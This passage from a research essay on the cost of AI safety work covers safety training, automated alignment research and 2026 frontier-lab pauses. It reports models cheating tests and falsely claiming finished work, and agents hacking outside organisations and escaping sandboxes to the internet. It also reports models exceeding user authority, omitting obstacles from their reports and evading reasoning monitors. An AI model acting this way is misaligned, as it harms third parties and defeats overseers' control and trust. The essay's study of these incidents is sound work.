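Recent papers mostly measure a narrower loss, the drop in a finished model's scores on standard tests when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, defines the alignment tax as a model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards. This definition leaves out calendar time and whatever the developer lost by rejecting certain designs.

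Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training can greatly reduce a model's performance. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of safe behavior. They used two sets of examples, one with long reasoning before each refusal and the other with a short, fixed thought. They measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful questions.

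| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but severely reduced the model's accuracy, leaving it lower than before the model learned to reason. The training took only ten minutes on eight chips, and the version with long reasoning took 15.

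Later work suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. Huang and colleagues had found that one model lost only about one percentage point on a science test when the safety examples came from a closely related model, although its harmful answers also fell less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the idea that examples do damage when they differ too much from what a model would normally write. Rewriting the examples to fit the model raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the short-refusal data and 21.2% for another set, compared with ordinary training. Models also lost more reasoning ability when the mismatch was larger.

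By November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reported almost no loss. They trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. Whenever a safety update would have weakened the model's reasoning, they removed the part of the update that conflicted. Average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely moved:

| Parameters | Before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|
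| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The average safety score of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0 to 92.8. The researchers also applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 86.6 to 85.3.

Still, some losses don't show up in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped six points on one of the two coding tests. It also refused far more harmless requests that looked harmful, going from about 5% before safety training to 48% after. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22% but made the model slightly less safe. A customer with a legitimate question would count each of those refusals as lost performance, though a mathematics test wouldn't measure them.

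The method also rewards a model for reasoning that looks safe. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists as an open question which kinds of training pressure make written reasoning less useful for catching bad behavior. If rewarding safe-looking reasoning is one of them, a project that relies on reading its AI's reasoning would have to avoid the method, however well it preserved test scores.

Developers can also start alignment earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data to the text a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The approach needs no new algorithm or architecture. The paper counts the difficulty of using a method as part of the alignment tax, since developers are more likely to adopt one that fits their existing process.

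The computing power needed for safety may also grow more slowly than models do. Canale reanalysed data on small text classifiers and found that the computing power needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much. Results differed for other risks. For flattery of the user, the growth was close enough to proportional that Canale could not tell whether larger models made the problem easier.

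Together, these results support the low-tax thesis for the safety training that companies do now. They are much weaker evidence that the tax would be low for a system that could defeat its overseers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps prevent misuse by its users, whereas MIRI worries mainly about what the AI itself would do.

### Which cost decides the outcome

Kokotajlo used imagined futures to show when each cost matters, but he did not claim that they were the most likely ones. In the one he calls "FOOM", a system that reaches some level of performance starts improving very quickly inside a single laboratory, and whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. The outcome depends on time, so a project whose system is twice as capable and half as expensive still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.

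If the threshold is sudden, a careful project should therefore spend money to save time wherever it can. It can also accept weaker performance, as long as its system still reaches the threshold. Kokotajlo thought that iterated amplification might do well here despite its cost, because investors would probably invest heavily in the first project able to build such a system. Refusing a design matters in this case mainly because it causes delay.

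In Kokotajlo's gradual future, the world economy speeds up over several decades and comes to depend on billions of AGI agents, with nobody in overall control. The most popular and successful designs shape what happens, so cost and performance determine the outcome. A delay of 100 days is about 1.4% of a 20-year transition, but a design that costs 10% more to run is at a disadvantage for as long as the difference lasts. Kokotajlo expected that training AIs to have human values would be slow to get right but would suit this future, because developers would have time to do it and the finished systems would lose little competitiveness.

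How much a restriction hurts an AI's performance can depend on the kind of competition it faces. Kokotajlo gives the example of an AI designed to avoid having a large impact on the world. It might do well enough in a gradually changing economy, but if a few powerful factions were struggling for control, it would be a poor adviser to their leaders, who would want plans with very large effects.

Much of the disagreement about the size of the tax therefore comes from disagreement about takeoff. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff and tries to keep aligned systems cheap and capable enough to compete, while Yudkowsky expects an abrupt one and asks when the aligned system will be finished. Results like those of Sun and colleagues are encouraging if takeoff is gradual, but nearly irrelevant if it is abrupt.

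Developers might also face ordinary competition for years before they reach a sudden threshold, in which case a performance tax could delay them indirectly. Suppose a careful company loses a third of its revenue because its products are slightly worse, and cuts its spending on computing power by a third. If the cost of a given level of performance halves every year, the company will reach the threshold about seven months later, even if it spends no extra time on safety.

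## Whether more people or AI labour could shorten the extra time

A careful project with plenty of money but little time could hire hundreds of alignment researchers, or run thousands of AI agents, and hope to finish two years of safety work in a few months. MIRI's writers doubt that this would save enough time, which is why Yudkowsky measured his minimum delay in serial time rather than total effort.

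### Work that has to happen in order

In 2022 Soares explained the problem with a made-up example. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of them into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years of consecutive work, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anything that brings AGI forward by two years is then fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work, because only 24 years remain for the four problems.

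Soares thought that research based on observing how AIs behave is the easiest to divide, because many people can study the same system at once. Work that needs new concepts is the hardest to divide. He doubted that anyone could have developed something like general relativity without spending years rethinking the subject. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation of researchers on a flawed theory before anyone sees what is wrong with it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough.

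This is also a reply to people who want to do most of the safety work at the end. Soares imagined a researcher who expects the best minds to turn to alignment once a dangerous AI is in front of them. He answered that even if they did, they would put in many researcher-years of work over only a few calendar years.

One commenter noted that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering can often go much faster with more people, as it did in wartime. The reply was that nobody yet knows what aligning an AGI would involve even in principle, so it is not yet an engineering problem. Neither side estimated how much alignment research has to be done in sequence. A few famous slow discoveries show that some research does, but they don't show that most alignment research does.

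### How much time a larger workforce saves

Let *s* be the share of the work that is serial, and *k* the factor by which extra labour speeds up the rest. Then

new duration = old duration × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Extra labour can't shorten steps that must be done one after another, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a safety delay is 24 months and half of the work is serial in this way, a workforce that does the other half ten times faster cuts the delay to 24 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 13.2 months. If only a tenth is serial, the delay falls to 24 × (0.1 + 0.09) = 4.6 months. Raising the speedup from ten times to 100 times saves only about one more month in the first case and two in the second.

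A project with a one-year lead that needs six months to use its AGI has six months left for safety work. With a tenfold speed-up of the work that can be done in parallel, it can finish 24 months of safety work in that time only if no more than a sixth of the work has to be done in sequence.

Ten times as many researchers will not necessarily make *k* equal to ten. Trammell (2026), an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard models of automated research leave out this limit.

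Trammell sees two main bottlenecks in AI research. Experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and combine what they find. AI agents have an advantage in this coordination because they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly, but copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

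AI might also shorten the serial part. Much of the conceptual work Soares describes is slow because people think slowly, and an AI may think faster. If AI did the serial half of the 24 months twice as fast and the rest ten times as fast, the delay would fall to 7.2 months instead of 13.2. Soares's argument therefore applies less to adding AI researchers than to adding human ones. It still applies to long training runs and to any thinking people have to do themselves.

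### Handing alignment research to AI

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano predicted that AIs would suggest ideas and spot problems in them well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could double it, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He accepted that this does not solve the problem, since AIs might fail where people had failed. But if both kinds of research speed up, faster AI progress does not necessarily leave less time for safety.

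Leike wanted to automate alignment research too. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he argued that developers should share their progress on alignment freely, because everyone benefits when AI is better aligned. He wanted this work to start as early as possible.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a plan inspired partly by Leike's. Developers build agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not secretly pursuing aims of their own. Each generation of agents then helps people judge whether the next one is safe. Once the agents are better than people at all the relevant work, they take over most of it. The hope is that if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, it will be able to do the research needed to align its successor.

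Even this plan has a serial part, because each generation has to pass its assessment before it can help with the next. If there are six generations and each assessment takes at least a month, the assessments take at least six months in total, however many agents work on them.

OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that such a system could also work on alignment, but the company says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace with capabilities.

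Yudkowsky thinks an AI that could solve alignment would be too dangerous to use until people had already solved alignment. In 2021 the researcher Richard Ngo suggested that the first AGI might be used to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would mean letting it write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than having it design microscopic machines. Ngo thought an AI might be very good at intellectual work without trying to achieve goals in the outside world.

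If Yudkowsky is right, a careful project has to finish most of its alignment work before it can safely use the AI that was meant to save it time. Christiano's answer depends on weaker AIs making useful contributions first.

### When rivals speed up too

The AI that helps a careful project can also help its rival. Suppose the project is 12 months ahead and needs 24 months of extra safety work, and then AI makes everyone's research ten times faster. The rival can catch up in 1.2 months, while the safety work takes 2.4 months, so the lead still covers only half of the delay. The only improvement is that an agreement to slow down would need to hold the rival back for 1.2 months instead of 12.

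The careful project does worse if safety work speeds up less than the rival's work on capabilities. In the table, AI speeds up the divisible part of each tenfold but not the serial part.

| Serial share of safety work | Serial share of rival's work | Safety delay | Remaining lead | Result for the careful project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 1.2 months short |
| 10% | None | 4.6 months | 1.2 months | 3.4 months short |
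| 50% | None | 13.2 months | 1.2 months | 12 months short |
| 50% | 50% | 13.2 months | 6.6 months | 6.6 months short |
| 10% | 50% | 4.6 months | 6.6 months | 2 months to spare |

Whether automation helps the careful project therefore depends on whether safety or capabilities research is more serial. A commenter asked Soares whether building an unaligned AGI also requires a lot of serial work, and guessed that Soares thought it did not. Cotton-Barratt thought AI might speed up capabilities research more than safety research because success in capabilities research is easier to measure. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about measurement.

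The table uses the same AI speedup for both projects, although a leader with better private models might speed up more than its rivals. It also leaves out work that depends on people outside the laboratory. If using the AGI to end the danger involves six months of negotiation between governments, faster research does not shorten the negotiation.

### Whether people can check the results

Suppose a piece of research takes ten days and an expert needs two more to check it. If AI does the research ten times faster, the whole process takes three days instead of 12, which is only four times faster. Even if the research took no time, the two days of checking would limit the speedup to six times. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

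Christiano expects checking research to be much easier than doing it, as it is in almost every other field. Bowkis and colleagues disagree about an important part of alignment. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear standard of success. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement consistently errs in the same direction. One example is deciding what a set of laboratory experiments implies about how a much more capable AI will behave.

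Another difficult task is combining many results into one estimate of the danger. Suppose that each of five tests would miss a dangerous AI one time in five. All five will miss it only about once in 3,000 times if their errors are independent, but they could all miss it one time in five if they rely on the same false assumption. Results produced by AI agents may be especially likely to share assumptions, because the agents have the same weights and training data.

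Bowkis and colleagues do not assume that the agents are trying to sabotage the research. Training on human approval can be enough to cause problems, because it removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Today's models already misreport their work when tasks are too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

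People can catch most of these errors now, and human researchers make undetected mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues have not shown how often automated alignment research would go wrong. They suggest either training agents on work that people can judge and hoping the skill carries over to work they can't, or breaking hard judgements into easier parts, as Christiano's iterated amplification does. Neither method yet deals reliably with errors that many results share.

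An undetected error also makes the safety delay look shorter than it is. A project might finish two years of planned research in three months and launch its AI without knowing that an important part of the research was wrong.

### What automated researchers have done so far

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could fix alignment problems that developers already know how to measure. Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic. The ten failures tested included flattering users, lying under pressure and obeying harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small model with about two to seven billion parameters.

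Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agent then posted the result for the other four to read and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not train the model on the tests or on a stronger model's answers, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

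For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the comparison favours the agents.

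In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The early version had already received some alignment training. It reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

AI can evidently do some alignment work very quickly when experiments are short and a test can score them. Five agents split 150 attempts, so each made about 30, one after another, in at most two days. If each attempt had taken a week, the same sequence would have lasted about seven months. More agents could have tried more ideas each week, but each attempt would still have taken a week. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only after an AI has worked for days, and worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

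The experiment also gives some evidence that agents do better when they share results. On flattery, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement when they could read each other's results and 17.1% when they could not, although this was a single run. The agents' methods were also similar, as Trammell would expect. On flattery, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-flattering answers.

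A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by luck. The researchers warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about AIs that try harder to hide their cheating.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions that had no score to improve. They took one question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data in a table differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original paper then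 reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did almost all the engineering without help. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, inconclusive experiments. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them the work was not good enough, they added caveats or made narrower claims instead of starting again. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on the question about tables.

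More time would probably not have helped. Both agents used less than half of their model budget, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that several extra weeks would have led the agents to a better approach. The agents could not recognise that they were thinking about the question in the wrong way and find a better one, which is close to the work that Soares considers serial. While people still have to do this work, running the experiments faster with agents does not shorten it.

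This shows only that these agents could not do such work, not that the work has to be slow. The study covers just two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models. Each review took an expert days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. The time needed is also another sign of how much human checking could slow automated research.

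### How much research developers have automated

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day a person worked in its research organisation. The company said in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

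People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law predicts.

Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work AI does entirely alone. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude was working at level 4 on 26% of this research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached level 5. The ratings come from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so they show who leads a task but not how much sooner it gets done.

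Surveys of staff have not settled that question either. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, criticised the small sample and question wording of a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR's own research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

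Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, even though Claude wrote a large majority of its code. If AI made the work it helped with ten times faster, a total speed-up of less than two would mean that more than 44% of the original work was still taking as long as before.

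Some of that 44% may be work that AI can't do yet, rather than work that has to be done in sequence, so the share could fall quickly. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce only about 20% of the published results in one test, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says they had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is a much more clearly defined task than the ones Kirgis and colleagues set.

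Most of the AI labour at Anthropic does not go to safety. Raj reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven work. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. A careful project could give safety a larger share, but unless it had more computing power than its rival, it would have less left for building the AGI.

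## How much time safety work has cost frontier developers

AI labour may one day shorten safety work, but developers have already had to decide how many weeks or months to spend on it. Several have held back a model or stopped training because of safety concerns, mostly in the second half of 2026. These delays show how much time competing companies have been willing to lose.

### From months of testing to days

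OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The following month, it wrote that it had spent more than six months making the model safer and better aligned. Some of that work also made GPT-4 a better product, just as the nine months of work on InstructGPT had improved GPT-3, so safety alone probably took less than six months.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its reasoning model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That would mean the same safety work now took less time, unless the automated tests missed the kind of problem that takes two months to find, in which case OpenAI was doing less safety work.

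In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A restricted release reduces a company's sales but delays its research little, because its staff can still use the model to build the next one.

### The break-ins and OpenAI's August pause

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a series of break-ins by AI agents that preceded the delays of that summer and autumn. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had broken into another company because a contractor had misconfigured a test. In September Google admitted that Gemini had broken into three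 companies in May, once by guessing passwords.

All four developers were testing how well their AI could hack when it reached real computers outside the test. Yudkowsky's careful project would have kept its AI away from the internet from the start. Much of the time that developers spent on security after the break-ins therefore went to work that such a project would have done earlier.

OpenAI's agents had also hacked four services that the company did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for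 release. That pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI described these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

On 7 August OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused any internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

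OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It did not say when the hold began. If it began when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the hold lasted about five and a half weeks.

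The pause probably slowed capabilities work more than safety work, because OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the secure systems first. A careful project would want a delay to have this effect, since stopping everything for two weeks would only have moved the whole schedule back.

The new monitoring also requires ongoing computing power and staff time. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

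If that work made up half of everything OpenAI ran, monitoring would add 10% to its computing bill. At the rate Christiano gives for falling AI costs, it would take about seven weeks to offset that increase. Monitoring could therefore set OpenAI back further than the pause, even without stopping any training runs.

On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running alignment projects, some of which changed its earliest training, so a few weeks of delay can explain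 only part of the improvement.

Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing that developers could handle such problems without an industry-wide slowdown.

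### An 11-day stop and a withheld model

Despite the August repairs, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, paused training of its most capable models, and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

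OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in free software that OpenAI uses, including Brotli, a data-compression tool built into much of the web's software. They also found mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these flaws and mistakes to move between systems and reach the live internet. The agents also found ways to send messages between systems that were supposed to be isolated.

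OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company was somewhat reassured that no agent had found an easy way to reach the internet while hiding its activity from the monitors.

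There is less outside evidence about the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that their trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

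During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied with how well it kept to what users had authorised or how it reported on its own work.

OpenAI never released that model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October the older model was due.

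The wait may not have produced a better-aligned model than the one already on sale. In OpenAI's safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work, which resembles a complaint about GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI may have improved a great deal on GPT-6.1, but these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra. In thezvi's view, similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become less reliable as models become more capable.

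### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay, unlike OpenAI's, was not prompted by an accident. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had raised its standards for training the next generation of models and did not yet meet them, so it moved pretraining from November to January. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

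Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was moving more than 100 others. Some were senior team leaders. The company also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Its staff now assess whether an important new algorithm would make a model less safe or harder to monitor before using it in training.

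Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One asked whether it had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would be egregious and that some employee would probably expose it. A third said that taking researchers off capabilities work is a sacrifice whatever happens to the training date. The staff transfers are better evidence of a real sacrifice than the six-week pause, though outsiders cannot easily check either.

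Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which quotes Amodei on "costly delays" to launches inside and outside the company. But the article notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top Mythos and Fable lines. Without dates for the paused launches, nobody outside the company can work out how long the delays were.

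The table gives the main delays of 2026.

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Research jobs cleared one by one | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The break-in, and Astra's hacking ability | The largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and tests | Up to about five and a half weeks |
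| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by Claude during tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Model releases | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of leading models | Security tests | 11 days |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authority | Release of that model | Work on a successor | Never released; successor came after 50 days |
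| Anthropic, November to January | Higher standards, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model | Other research | At least six weeks |

### Whether the delayed companies lost their place

OpenAI does not seem to have lost much ground through its pauses. It began releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. Rivals released models while GPT-6.1 was on hold, including Anthropic's updates and Google's new Gemini 4 models. Yet Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that, when Astra came out, OpenAI claimed it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. This is only one test, and OpenAI chose it, but a developer that could no longer compete could not easily have made the claim.

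The effect on Anthropic will take longer to appear. Starting a model six weeks late will not affect customers until the month it would have gone on sale. Investors were not alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock-market debut. But share prices move for many reasons, and the same essay reassured investors that Amodei still opposed a full pause.

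These cases are a poor test of what happens to a company that slows down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some of their work in August, and by November both had delayed a model. When two rivals both pause briefly, neither loses much ground to the other. MIRI's argument concerns a rival that doesn't pause, and no leading developer has yet taken a long pause while its closest competitor continued at full speed.

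A company can also delay a release without falling behind in research. In late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models better than any public system at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control. Some might never go on sale, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which draws on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people. One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories.

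A research version of Claude had already helped a mathematician with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A developer with such a model can use it to build the next one whether or not customers have access. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk. To gain time for safety, a developer has to slow training and internal use. The training pauses that have ended lasted weeks.

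### Weeks against a 50% delay

OpenAI's two general training pauses total 25 days. Yudkowsky expects a safe project to take at least six months longer if ordinary development would take a year, which is about seven times the length of those pauses. He expects a longer project to lose two years, and Anthropic would need about 17 six-week delays to lose that much time.

Repeated delays could bring the slowdown closer to Yudkowsky's figure. If Anthropic started a new generation of models every six months and postponed each by six weeks, its schedule would lengthen by 23%, nearly half of his percentage. This assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research also pauses during each delay, whereas Lifland's estimate of two or three days assumes that it continues.

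METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, stopping for six weeks means losing about as much progress as stopping for 12 weeks would have the year before.

These numbers give some support to the view that safety need not take much time. After serious failures, OpenAI rebuilt much of the security around its research and resumed training within weeks. It then released a model that passed a test its predecessor had often failed, and the company remained competitive.

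These numbers would also be small if the companies had stopped safety work too early. OpenAI and Anthropic set their own standards and decided when they had met them. No system they later trained or released has been shown to meet MIRI's standard, which requires alignment to hold in an AI strong enough to defeat its developers. OpenAI's August repairs missed the configuration error that let a model onto the internet in September. Its agents then found other ways out, and the next model OpenAI released was better at evading some of the company's monitors.

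In his essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but considers even its best standards "woefully inadequate". He says the essay does not explain why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out that it could not.

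The delays therefore measure how much time these companies chose to spend on safety, which could be far less than an aligned AGI requires. They also leave out safety work that never stopped a training run, such as OpenAI's monitoring and the work of researchers Anthropic moved from capabilities. To test Yudkowsky's figure, a developer would have to continue its safety work until independent experts agreed that its system was safe, then compare when it finished with when an equally capable rival finished without doing that work.

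## How far ahead the leading developers have been since 2022

A developer that stops training for six weeks will be overtaken unless its closest rival is at least six weeks behind. MIRI's writers asked for a lead of one to two years. Researchers have now compared well over a hundred models released since the start of 2023, which makes it possible to estimate the actual leads.

### Lags in months and gaps in points

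A capability lag is the time one developer takes to match a level of performance that another has reached. Many studies look at open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the number of months between the release of a new open model and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

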